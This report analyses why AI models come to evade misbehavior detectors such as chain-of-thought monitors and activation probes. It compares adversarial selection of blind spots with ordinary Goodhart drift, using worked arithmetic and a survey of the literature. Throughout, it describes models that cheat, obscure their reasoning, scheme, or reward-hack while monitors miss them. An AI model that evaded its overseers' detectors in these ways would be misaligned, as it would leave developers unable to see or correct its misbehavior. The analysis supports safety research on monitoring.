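# Why AI models come to evade misbehavior detectors: adversarial selection or ordinary Goodhart drift

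## Detectors, optimization and the ways a proxy can fail

A misbehavior detector is a tool that scores an AI model's outputs, written reasoning or internal activity for signs of bad conduct, such as lying to a user or cheating on a task. Developers use detectors to decide which outputs to block or send to a human reviewer, and some also use them to decide what to reward in training. Researchers have repeatedly found that a detector that works well on a model works worse after further training. The misbehavior continues, but the detector no longer flags it. This report calls that outcome evasion, whether or not the model intends it.

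AI models may come to evade misbehavior detectors because training selects for whatever the detectors miss. Another explanation is that a detector is an imperfect proxy (a measurable stand-in for what the developers want) and fails as other proxies do under optimization, through noise and changing data. Telling these explanations apart requires understanding what detectors take as input, how their scores influence a model, and what theorists already know about how proxies fail.

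### What detectors read and how they err

The simplest detectors read a model's outputs, such as its answers, its code and the commands it runs. Often the detector is a second language model instructed to look for lies or cheating. A detector can also question the model. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) describes an earlier lie detector that asks a model a set of unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie.

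A chain-of-thought monitor has more evidence to work with, because reasoning models write out a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) defines the monitor as an automated system that reads this text along with other relevant information and flags suspicious interactions, which developers can then block, replace with safer actions or review. The paper gives two reasons to expect the text to be informative. Models have to use it as working memory on hard enough tasks, and they tend to think out loud on easier ones anyway. Models that cheat have written things as plain as "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Reinforcement learning on outcomes rewards only the final answer, so it puts no direct pressure on a model to make its reasoning look innocent. Monitorability, meaning how well a monitor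 can tell from the information it has whether a model is misbehaving, therefore depends partly on how developers train the model.

A probe classifies a response using the model's internal activity instead of the text. Cundy and Gleave used logistic regression, a simple classifier, to estimate how likely a response is to be deceptive from the numbers in the model's middle layer at the end of the response. They fitted the probe on labeled honest and deceptive responses that made up 5% of their dataset. A probe can be applied to the model being trained or to a frozen copy of the starting model that processes the same text. Cundy and Gleave report results for the starting model's activity, so in their experiments training can change the probe's output only by changing the text.

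All these detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a case is flagged. The threshold determines two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases the detector flags. The miss rate is the share of misbehavior it fails to flag, or one minus the true positive rate. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives. Cundy and Gleave's probe caught about 35% of deceptive responses when they allowed practically no false positives, and 99.8% when they allowed a false positive rate of 25%.

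Developers have good reason to keep false alarms rare. Suppose one output in a thousand is bad, and a detector catches 95% of the bad ones with a false positive rate of 1%. Out of a million outputs, it flags 950 bad ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so a reviewer works through more than ten false alarms for each real case. Raising the threshold for flagging reduces the false alarms, but the detector then misses more of the bad outputs.

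Miss rates are also hard to measure, because one has to know about the misbehavior the detector missed. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) gets around this by using both a faulty reward and a true one, and counting an attempt as cheating if it scored high on the first and low on the second. On average, the chain-of-thought monitor flagged 18% of the cheating attempts, a miss rate of 82%. By contrast, Cundy and Gleave cite earlier probes that caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. Such figures describe a detector on a particular model and a particular kind of misbehavior, and may not hold for others.

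### How a score becomes pressure on a model

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. The most direct use of a detector in training is to subtract its score from that reward:

reward = task reward − λ × detector score

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Cundy and Gleave mention an experiment by Baker and colleagues that built a chain-of-thought monitor into the training loop in this way. Their own design is more roundabout. They imagine cheap labelers who prefer deceptive responses because they fail to see through them, and expensive labelers who do see through them. When the probe raises a flag, the response goes to an expensive labeler. In their simulation this comes down to three payoffs: 2 for a lie that the probe misses, 1 for a truthful response and −1 for a lie that the probe catches. The detector touches nothing else in the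 training. Even so, as Cundy and Gleave point out, the best policy under those payoffs is still to lie wherever the probe will miss it (a policy is the model seen as a rule for choosing outputs).

A developer can also use the detector to choose among answers or models instead of changing a model's weights. It can generate several answers and keep the one with the cleanest score. It can also compare several models, or several checkpoints of one model, and release whichever the detector rates best. Korbak and colleagues suggest something similar, that developers might return to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability degrades. They also describe a slower kind of selection, in which developers use a monitor to find and patch flawed training environments, then train again. This cycle might put "evolutionary pressure" on the chain of thought across runs, even though no single run penalizes it.

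### Best-of-n selection and KL divergence

Choosing among samples is the easiest case to analyze. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n independent answers to a prompt, a scoring function ranks them, and the developer keeps the top one. With n = 1, selection has no effect. As n grows, the selected answers look less and less like the starting model's typical output.

The usual measure of that shift is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For a new distribution q and a starting distribution p it is

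KL(q ‖ p) = average over outputs y drawn from q of ln( q(y) / p(y) )

This quantity averages the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, over outputs drawn from the new distribution. It is measured in nats and is zero if the two distributions are identical.

For best-of-n the figure follows from a short calculation. Rank all possible outputs by score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a single draw from the starting model has a rank u spread evenly over the scale. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ, and so the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. Since the average of ln u comes to −1/n,

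KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 100, this gives 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. Ten samples give 1.4 nats and a thousand give 5.9. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used up to 60,000 samples in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, but even that many give only about 10 nats.

The formula comes with a condition that much of the literature left unstated. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound on the true divergence and is not exact in general. Their counterexample is a model with two outputs, each with probability one half. Selection can move this model by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every output is rare, more precisely when n² times the probability of the likeliest output is far below 1. Long free-text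 answers usually meet that condition, unlike one-word answers.

KL divergence is also used in reinforcement learning to limit how far a model moves from its starting point. Developers often train a model to maximize reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model, so a larger β keeps the two closer. Beirami and colleagues give the known exact solution, which multiplies the starting model's probability of each output by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

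Optimization strength, meaning how far training or selection moves a model toward high reward, is often measured in nats of KL divergence for these reasons. But Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare methods, because they found that reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimization. Some changes to a model also increase the divergence without affecting the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior considerably while adding few nats.

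### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

Goodhart's law is the general account of why proxies fail under pressure. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms by which this happens. They imagine a regulator with a true goal G who can see only a metric M and keeps whatever scores above a threshold on it. With a misbehavior detector, the developer is the regulator, good conduct is G and a clean score is M.

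In *regressional* Goodhart, the metric M equals the goal G plus noise. Whatever scores highest on M probably has both a high G and favorable noise, so its true value is lower than its score by an amount that depends on the size of the noise. This happens with any imperfect metric. A developer who keeps whichever of a hundred answers the detector scores as cleanest is selecting partly for honesty and partly for the detector's random error.

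In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. The metric may have been a simplification that fitted only the ordinary range, or the world may work differently outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant use the example of instruments that read too low when the wind exceeds their design tolerance. A monitor can fail this way when it was tuned on plain English reasoning but has to score reasoning that long training has made less legible.

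In the *causal* case, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link. A teacher who alters grades raises M without improving learning. Similarly, a developer who trains a model not to write "Let's hack" may remove only a symptom of cheating.

*Adversarial* failure happens when an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's makes the proxy fail. The agent may know which metric the regulator will use and arrange for high scores to serve its own ends. Or the regulator may offer an incentive that backfires, called a "cobra effect" after the story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras and so led people to breed them. Another example would be a model that knows a monitor reads its reasoning and so keeps its plans out of the text.

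The adversarial category has drawn the most criticism. A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that it is too broad to be very useful. The post also objects that the category is defined in terms of agents, while regressional and extremal failure (and perhaps causal failure) are defined statistically, which makes it hard to prove that the categories are exclusive or exhaustive. Its author later decided that Goodhart's law is hard to capture in any single formalism, and so objected less to the mixed definitions, but still wanted the adversarial category divided. The post also doubts that regressional error is an instance of the law, since selection doesn't make a noisy measure any worse than it already was. In a reply, Manheim conceded that the adversarial category had been less clear than the others, and added that failures with several agents are really the single-agent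 failures again, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

If Manheim is right, "adversarial" identifies who causes a failure, while the other categories describe how it happens. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024), a Stanford course project by Kai Fronsdal, rebuilds the taxonomy on that basis. It separates mechanisms, including regressional and extremal, from two processes that can trigger any of them. In the "naive" process, the failure arises from honest optimization of the proxy, and in the "adversarial" process, an agent deliberately exploits it. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness* goes further and removes the agent, treating adversarial failure as one case of an environment that changed between the time someone learned how it worked and the time they acted on that knowledge. This is simpler, but it omits what matters most for a detector, whether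 the environment changes specifically toward cases the detector gets wrong.

### Drift, selection and deliberate evasion

Three explanations of evasion need separate names.

In *ordinary Goodhart drift*, a detector loses accuracy because optimization selects for some of the detector's random error, or moves the model's behavior away from the data developers used to build the detector. This process doesn't particularly favor blind spots, the kinds of misbehavior that the detector misses.

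*Adversarial selection* means that training rewards undetected misbehavior and so concentrates the model's behavior in the detector's blind spots, whether or not the model in any sense intends to hide. The expectation that this will happen comes from computer security, where people usually assume that something will eventually find any weakness.

Suppose that half of a model's responses to some kind of question are lies, and that a detector catches 95% of the lies and never flags the truth. Suppose also that β is 1 and the payoffs are those in Cundy and Gleave: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful response and −1 for a detected lie. The ideal KL-penalized policy then multiplies the probability of every undetected lie by e², of every truthful response by e, and of every detected lie by 1/e, before rescaling. Lies fall from 50% of responses to about 21%, but undetected lies rise from 2.5%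 of responses to about 11%, and the detector now misses 51% of lies instead of 5%.

Now suppose everything is the same, except that misses are random, with a 5% chance of a miss each time the detector scores a lie. Every lie then has the same average payoff, 0.05 × 2 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.85. Lying falls to about 14% of responses, and the miss rate stays at 5%.

Real detectors lie somewhere between these two cases. A probe gives the same text the same score every time, so its errors on that text never change. If those errors are scattered too irregularly across possible responses for a model to learn a pattern, they act much like random noise. Much of the dispute depends on an empirical question, which is how far the errors of real detectors follow learnable patterns.

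The method of search may also matter. In a 2019 forum question, *How does Gradient Descent Interact with Goodhart*, Scott Garrabrant contrasted sampling, as in best-of-n, with local search, which improves a candidate step by step as training does. He suspected that a proxy could remain reliable under heavy sampling but fail under local search. Peter Schmidt-Nielsen and a co-author tested this on toy neural networks, using one network as the true value and another, fitted to 50 points of the first, as the proxy. They compared random points with points found by 50 steps of gradient-based search on the proxy, always at equal proxy scores. The searched points had lower true values, while picking the best of 100 random points showed no such penalty. When they instead fitted the proxy to the slopes of the true function, the result reversed and the searched points did better. Networks with ten neurons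 per layer provide little evidence about language models, and the reversal rules out any general law, but the experiment shows that points with equal proxy scores can differ in true value depending on how the search found them.

*Deliberate evasion* is a stronger claim than adversarial selection. It means that the model's computation represents the fact that something may flag it, and that the model acts to avoid the flag. Korbak and colleagues list as an open worry that a model might learn, from training or from its prompt, that a monitor reads its reasoning, and obscure the reasoning on purpose. A rising miss rate alone cannot establish deliberate evasion, because adversarial selection can produce the same lapse in detection. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, allows for both, writing that agents can "stumble into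 or intentionally exploit" the weak points of a metric.

Deliberate evasion fits the adversarial category and ordinary drift fits the regressional and extremal ones, but adversarial selection fits none of the categories neatly. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial category requires an agent with its own goals, whereas the calculation above involves only a rule that raises some probabilities and lowers others. Gao and colleagues were equally strict, reserving the category for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. They did not expect this from the GPT-3 models in their experiments, which they judged too weak. In the scheme of *A Model of Goodhart's Law*, adversarial selection would count as naive, because the optimizer only pursues its proxy.

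Yet it does not behave like noise either, since noise gives training nothing to concentrate on. Extremal failure is the closest match, because training does move the model into regions where the detector is wrong. But in unfamiliar regions a detector could also err by flagging too much, and a reward for undetected misbehavior selects only the errors where the detector flags too little. In a footnote, Manheim and Garrabrant mention a similar process, evolutionary selection, in which each generation of states grows out of those selected in the one before. They leave it aside as unnecessary for presenting the basic dynamics. Reinforcement learning against a detector resembles that process more closely than it resembles the single threshold in their main model.

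## The case that training searches out a detector's blind spots

The belief that training will find a detector's blind spots draws on what the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the security mindset in *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional* (2008). Engineers think about how to make things work, while people with this mindset think about how to make them fail. One of his examples is SmartWater, a liquid with an identifier linked to a particular owner, who paints it on valuables to prove ownership. Schneier thought it would be better to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police. He also suggests asking whether one could follow the letter of a law but get around its spirit, as a model would if it misbehaved and still got a clean score from a detector.

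Schneier's examples involve a thief or a cheat, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies the same mindset where there is no adversary. His dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) has a security expert imagine a program that takes one kilobyte of input at a time. About 10²⁴⁰⁰ inputs are possible, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. If the inputs are unrelated to the flaw, even a billion a second will not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may find one. When the listener concludes that security is hard because attackers are clever, the expert says this is almost right, but "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Anything that selects systematically for an outcome can push a program into states its designers never imagined.

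Yudkowsky acknowledges in *AI safety mindset* that the analogy has a limit, since an AI is not an adversary at all if everything goes right. But the burden of proof carries over. A cryptographer needs a design that withstands every attack an opponent could think of, whereas a bridge designer only needs to find one design that stands up. Anyone who predicts what an optimizer will settle on has the cryptographer's burden, because the prediction implies that every other possible result scores lower. So a developer who subtracts a detector's score from a model's reward assumes that no form of misbehavior scores better than honest work. A 95% detection rate gives little support to that assumption, because the rate is an average over the misbehavior that turned up in testing, and the assumption fails if even one form of misbehavior scores better.

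### How selection magnifies rare cases

Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) illustrates this with a million numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A number picked at random has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4 (the post's figure of 0.006% also counts numbers below −4). The largest of the million almost certainly exceeds 4, because about 32 of them do.

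His other example concerns small errors in the target. Someone draws random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and keeps the one farthest from 0.499. With ten draws, the number kept may be near either end. With a million, it is almost certainly right next to 1. If the target is 0.501 instead, the number kept from a million draws is almost certainly right next to 0. The difference of two thousandths hardly matters under weak selection but reverses the result under strong selection. By the same logic, an error in a detector could be too small to show up in testing and still determine the outcome of a long training run.

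Garrabrant adds that he means any optimization, adversarial or not, so his argument can't separate the two explanations of evasion. Picking the extreme of a noisy score also amplifies the noise, which is ordinary Goodhart drift. Adversarial selection also requires undetected misbehavior to score higher than honest work, because selection makes it rarer if it scores lower.

Ben Pace took up the phrase in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019), writing that optimization amplifies the differences between what he says he wants and what he actually wants. He focuses mainly on what happens after someone discovers such a difference.

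### Why a patch may not hold

The obvious response to a blind spot is to patch it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said in a debate that one would have to be "rather incompetent" not to have a way of adding terms to an AI's objective when unforeseen bad behavior appears. Pace, who quotes him, replies that someone who patches a flaw and then relaxes is assuming that no powerful optimizer will look for similar flaws.

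*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the explanatory essay site Arbital, gives the standard account of why the similar flaws matter. Suppose X is the best option by some criterion, and the designers add a penalty that they think covers X. The next-best option is then likely to be a close variant of X that the penalty just fails to cover. In the article's example, an AI has the goal of making people happy, and as it grows more capable, it thinks of giving them heroin. The programmers penalize that, but each penalty they add works only until the AI's range of options widens again. After they penalize heroin, it turns to cocaine. After they penalize every drug on the prohibited list, it starts to think about inventing a new one. After they penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, it plans to have a separate machine do it, then to pay people to do it, and then to advertise voluntary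 heroin use.

According to Arbital, the pattern should recur under three conditions:

- The system is searching for whatever meets some criterion, so that blocking X leaves in place the reason X looked good.
- The domain is too rich for anyone to list everything that resembles X. In tic-tac-toe one can forbid the center square and be sure that no other square is almost the center.
- The designers have no exact definition of what they want. A chess program escapes the problem because it can identify a won position exactly, however complicated the play that leads there.

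Training against a misbehavior detector usually meets all three conditions. The task reward that made cheating attractive remains after developers add the penalty, a model can vary any lie in endless ways, and developers use a detector because they can't define good conduct exactly. The argument is weaker for tasks with a complete automatic check, such as a formal proof, where a wrong answer fails no matter what the model writes around it. Arbital also draws a parallel with human behavior under the law, where businesses often respond to a ban on a profitable practice by moving to a similar one that barely satisfies the letter of the ban.

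In the comments below the article, a critic agreed with most of it but doubted that the problem would matter. He thought reasonable people wouldn't try to build a system that maximizes one thing minus an ad hoc penalty for another, because such a design looks doomed from the start. The reply was a promise to state more clearly that the problem comes from maximizing over a rich domain where nobody can specify the right values precisely. The critic was probably right about systems built around a single explicit goal. But in experiments since then, Baker and colleagues have trained models on a task reward minus λ times a detector's score, which has exactly the form he thought nobody would choose.

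Pace's illustration is a prison whose staff give inmates office work. The guards start to watch office block 17, where they reward good work and punish plotting. Inmates who had planned a tunnel from block 17 now dig it from block 18, so the prison gets more useful work out of them but is no more secure. The story illustrates deliberate evasion better than selection, because the inmates know where the guards are looking. To illustrate selection, suppose instead that the inmates dig at random, without considering the guards, and the guards transfer anyone they catch. After a while, the only tunnels left are in the blocks that nobody watches.

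One reply to Pace disputes that the detector faces strong adversarial pressure from the start. It argues that a random failure comes first and then turns into adversarial optimization, which is hard to correct, so developers need a very low failure rate more than they need protection from an opponent. That seems a fair description of a detector used only for monitoring. But once the detector's score is part of the reward, training acts on the detector's failures from the first update.

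### Fixes that hide problems

Yudkowsky applied the argument directly to detectors in 2022, in item 27 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will end in disaster. He acknowledged that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts, but wrote that the developer is also "partially optimizing for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". He didn't estimate the size of either effect there, and most of the later disagreement is about their relative size.

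Another item on the list gives a reason to think the second part could be large. Yudkowsky writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A detector trained on human labels may pick up those errors, and its misses would then follow a pattern that a model can learn.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) describes a software executive who starts paying developers for changes that reduce the number of error messages on the manager's dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also stop their code from reporting problems. Customers have the same trouble as before or worse, and the executive can no longer see it. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and the ratings become its reward, likewise fixes some problems and makes the remaining ones harder to notice,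 so AI developers lose the chance to spot them and try again.

He argues that none of this takes cunning. Large organizations hide problems without anyone consciously trying to, he writes, because "selection pressure suffices". Human raters systematically overlook some things, and training on their ratings selects for those things even when the network has little ability. His example is a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hold itself in front of the ball, so that it looked to a human observer like a grasp. The network controlling the hand presumably had no notion of an observer, but training favored outputs that fooled the raters because they got higher ratings.

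This is good evidence that selection can produce evasion in a weak system, but weaker evidence about how often that happens. A commenter on Wentworth's post raised that issue, accusing him of a false choice between worlds where trial and error works and worlds where it fails. The commenter argued that RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, and could do more good than harm if developers don't overuse it. Wentworth answered that problems people can easily notice will get fixed anyway, because customers complain and companies respond. His answer addresses where safety researchers should spend their time, but not how much RLHF hides.

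*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a post about training against chain-of-thought monitors and other proxies, quotes Yudkowsky's item 27 and a 2025 warning by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls training on interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique". The post accepts that such training partly optimizes for concealed misbehavior and calls this very dangerous. But it concludes that developers should probably train on some proxies, because today's alignment methods already reward whatever looks good to a human or AI judge, and the resulting models seem fairly well aligned. The essay *Deep Deceptiveness* is more pessimistic. It imagines developers who train a young AI against every hint of deception, and argues that the AI can still end up deceiving them. If deceiving people would serve the AI's objectives, its general problem-solving skills will tend to combine in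 ways that exploit this. None of the individual steps looks deceptive, so a detector that checks one thought at a time would have nothing to flag.

### The arithmetic without a schemer

A simple example with hypothetical numbers shows how far selection alone can go. Suppose a starting model is honest in 90% of its samples, misbehaves and is caught in 9.9%, and misbehaves undetected in 0.1%, so the detector misses 1% of misbehavior. Suppose also that the detector always gives the same verdict on the same sample.

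The developer first discards every flagged sample, which leaves 90.1% of the original set. Misbehavior falls from 10% of samples to 0.11% (0.1/90.1), but the detector misses all of what is left. Someone who tracked only the miss rate would see it rise from 1% to 100% and might suspect that the model had learned to hide, even though the developer had only removed the cases the detector could catch. Training the model to imitate the remaining samples would make honesty and unseen misbehavior more common by the same factor, 1.11.

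Now let rewards differ. Honest samples earn 0, unseen misbehavior earns Δ, and caught misbehavior earns so little that it all but disappears. A coding model might be in this position if it can't solve a problem honestly but can write something that passes the tests. The developer trains for the highest value of

average reward − β × KL(q ‖ p)

where p is the starting model and q the trained one. The exact solution that Beirami and colleagues give is q\* = p × e^(reward/β) / Z, where Z is the rescaling constant. Substituting it into the definition of KL divergence gives

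average reward − β × KL(q ‖ p) = β ln Z − β × KL(q ‖ q\*)

The term β ln Z does not depend on q. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so the best choice is q = q\*. It follows that

unseen misbehavior / honesty = (0.1 / 90) × e^(Δ/β) = e^(Δ/β) / 900

With Δ = 1, unseen misbehavior becomes as common as honesty when e^(1/β) = 900, or β = 1/ln 900 ≈ 0.147. Cutting the detector's miss rate tenfold, so that 0.01% goes unseen, lowers this threshold only to β = 1/ln 9000 ≈ 0.110.

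| β, with Δ = 1 | Final share of unseen misbehavior if it starts at 0.1% | Final share if it starts at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 0.147 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.110 | 91% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 71% |

If a developer lowered β gradually from 1, unseen misbehavior would stay rare for a long time and then rise rapidly, much like the jump in Garrabrant's second example. The better detector delays this rise only slightly, because a tenfold cut in misses adds only ln 10 to the value of Δ/β at which honesty loses its majority. But if Δ = 0, the factor e^(Δ/β) is 1 for every β, so unseen misbehavior stays at 0.11% however hard the developer trains.

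Reinforcement learning approaches such an optimum in small steps. If each round of updates doubled the odds of undetected misbehavior relative to honesty, odds that started at 1 to 900 would exceed 1 to 1 after ten rounds. Odds that started at 1 to 9,000 would take fourteen. The model never needs to represent the detector or anything else about its overseers, so the objection that nothing in training "thinks back" doesn't change the arithmetic.

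### When honesty wins anyway

The illustration treats honesty and unseen misbehavior as separate quantities that grow or shrink according to their rewards, but in a real network they share the same weights. Penalizing the lies that a detector catches might therefore also make the model less likely to tell lies that the detector would miss.

The forum post *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* builds this hope into a three-group model of selection. Its groups are whole models that a training process might produce: aligned ones, schemers that a monitor catches at least some of the time, and schemers that evade it. If training eliminates the schemers that get caught and does nothing else, both aligned models and uncaught schemers become more likely by the same factor, exactly as the samples did above. To allow for training that does more, the post defines a generalization coefficient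 R. This is the ratio of aligned models to uncaught schemers after training, divided by the same ratio before it. Uncaught schemers become no more likely than they were only if

R ≥ 1 + P(caught) / P(aligned)

With the proportions used here, the threshold is 1 + 9.9/90, or 1.11. In the KL-penalized model, R equals e^(−Δ/β), so any positive Δ puts R below 1. R reaches 1.11 only if unseen misbehavior earns less reward than honesty, by about a tenth of β.

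This implies, surprisingly, that developers should be more cautious the more scheming they catch. If the monitor caught half of the candidate models and 49.9% were aligned, the threshold would be about 2. Training would then have to double the odds of getting an aligned model rather than an uncaught schemer just to keep uncaught schemers from becoming more likely. The post adds that this worry is greater if the caught examples come from many different checkpoints than if they all come from one.

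This threshold is strict. In the illustration, plain filtering with R = 1 fails it because unseen misbehavior rises from 0.1% to 0.11%, even though total misbehavior falls by a factor of about 90. Whether filtering is still worthwhile depends on what happens to the misbehavior that the detector catches. If a reviewer stops all of it before it does harm, filtering has little benefit, and the small increase in unseen misbehavior means it does more harm than good. If flagged outputs still waste users' time or get past the reviewer, filtering is clearly worthwhile.

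Nobody has a good way to measure R in advance. The post suggests building several monitors with unrelated errors, training against some and testing with the others, but concedes that even this wouldn't guarantee how a model behaves in situations nobody measured. One commenter doubted that enough unrelated monitors exist. The MIRI dialogue similarly warns about piling up defenses, using the example that seven hidden keys are hardly safer than two, because an attacker who has obtained the first two has probably found a method that will get the rest. Several detectors built on the same labels may likewise share a blind spot, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence about R.

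There is at least one general reason to expect Δ to be positive on difficult tasks. *Why “training against scheming” is hard* contrasts scheming with things that developers already train models not to do, such as revealing secrets. Models face no steady pressure to reveal secrets. But AI is most valuable when it achieves difficult goals, so models face constant pressure to get results, which works against any training not to scheme. This argument applies best where honest effort fails and a shortcut appears to succeed. On a task that the model can do properly, honest work may earn just as much, which makes Δ zero. The same model and detector could therefore produce evasion on some tasks and none on others. In their lie-detector experiment, Cundy and Gleave chose payoffs that make Δ equal to 1.

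### What training can find

The formula for the optimum covers every possible output, however rare, but training can reward only what the model produces. If unseen misbehavior makes up 0.1% of samples, a run of 100,000 samples contains about 100 cases, which is plenty for training to reinforce. If it makes up one in a million, the same run contains 0.1 cases on average, so about nine runs in ten would contain none. Training might then never find the blind spot, even if the formula predicts that it eventually will.

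Suppose the scoring function in best-of-n selection prefers undetected misbehavior to everything else, so that one case among n samples is enough to win. For an even chance of drawing one, a developer would need about 690 samples if such cases make up 0.1% of outputs, 6,900 at 0.01%, and 690,000 at one in a million. A detector that misses a tenth as much makes this search ten times longer, whereas the same improvement lowered the critical β by only a quarter in the KL-penalized optimum. A better detector therefore offers more protection when training is limited by what it happens to sample than when it is limited by the strength of the pressure.

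MIRI's example of the one-kilobyte program is an extreme case of the sampling limit. Only about one input in 10²³⁰⁰ is bad, so sampling from the ordinary distribution would never turn one up. The attacker in the dialogue succeeds by understanding the program, and a reward signal does not provide that understanding. The security argument is therefore strongest when the blind spot is common enough for the starting model to reach by chance, or when the model is capable enough to work out where it is. The second case would be deliberate evasion, which the arithmetic above does not support.

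Training can also reach a blind spot that the starting model almost never enters. The simplest way is a longer run, since 100 million samples would contain about 100 cases of something that happens once in a million. Training can also get there gradually, as in Arbital's story, where each new plan is a small change from the last. Many detectors return a graded score, and if a developer subtracts that score from the reward, a response that looks slightly less suspicious gets slightly more reward. Training can then move step by step toward a region that it would never have hit by chance, provided the scores fall along the way. A detector that returns only a yes or a no adds no reward for getting closer, so a one-in-a-million blind spot should be harder to reach when the developer trains against that kind of detector than against a graded score.

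## The case that detectors fail through ordinary proxy error

A detector can lose accuracy during training even if nothing pulls the model toward the detector's blind spots. Any imperfect measure overrates the cases it ranks highest, and a measure fitted on one kind of data often becomes unreliable on another. On this view, these two familiar failures account for most of what looks like evasion.

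### What noise alone can do

Manheim and Garrabrant model regressional error as a metric M that equals the goal G plus normally distributed noise. Suppose the noise has the same variance as G, and measure everything in standard deviations of G from its average. M then has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so a developer who keeps the best-scoring of 100 answers gets an average score of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. How much of that is real follows from

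expected G, given M = M × variance of G / (variance of G + variance of noise)

With equal variances, the fraction is one half, so the chosen answer is 1.77 standard deviations better than average and the other 1.77 comes from luck.

| Answers sampled | Average score of the winner | Its average true quality | Average true quality with a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
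| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

As the developer samples more answers, the gap between the chosen answer's score and its true quality (G) widens, but its true quality keeps improving. Each tenfold increase in the number of samples adds less improvement than the one before, as it would with a perfect detector. The noise removes a constant 29% of the possible improvement, so choosing among 100 answers improves quality about as much as choosing among 16 with a perfect detector. If the noise had nine times the variance of G, the best of 100 would still be 0.79 standard deviations better than average.

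Gao and colleagues state more generally that if the true reward is normally distributed, and the noise is independent of it and either normal or confined to a narrow range, then the true reward must keep rising with the proxy. In their experiments the true reward eventually fell, so they inferred that the noise violated these assumptions or that another kind of Goodhart failure occurred.

Even this mild kind of error can make it look as if a model has learned to beat a detector. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are lies. A detector's suspicion scores average 0 for honest answers and 2 for lies, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the developer flags everything above 1.645. The detector then flags 5% of honest answers and misses 36% of lies. If the developer instead samples ten answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the lowest score, lies fall from 10% of answers to about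 0.15%. But the kept answers almost never score above the threshold, so the detector misses practically every remaining lie.

Noise alone has raised the miss rate from 36% to nearly 100%, but undetected lies have fallen from 3.6% of all answers to 0.15%. In the earlier example of adversarial selection, which used the payoffs from the lie-detector experiment, undetected lies rose from 2.5% to about 11%. The share of all outputs that are undetected misbehavior is therefore more informative than the miss rate, though harder to measure.

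### Rare errors and errors that depend on conduct

The reassuring result also depends on how often large errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, compare light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, with heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. They prove that weakening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit if error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no better than the starting model.

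For example, suppose an output that the proxy overrates by 1,000 points turns up once in a million samples, and one that it overrates by 10,000 points turns up once in a hundred million. A model that produces the first kind of output 1% of the time raises its average reward by 10 points, with a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.08 nats. Producing the second kind 0.1% of the time adds the same 10 points with a divergence of only about 0.01 nats. Almost everything else the model writes can stay the same, so its reward rises without any improvement in quality.

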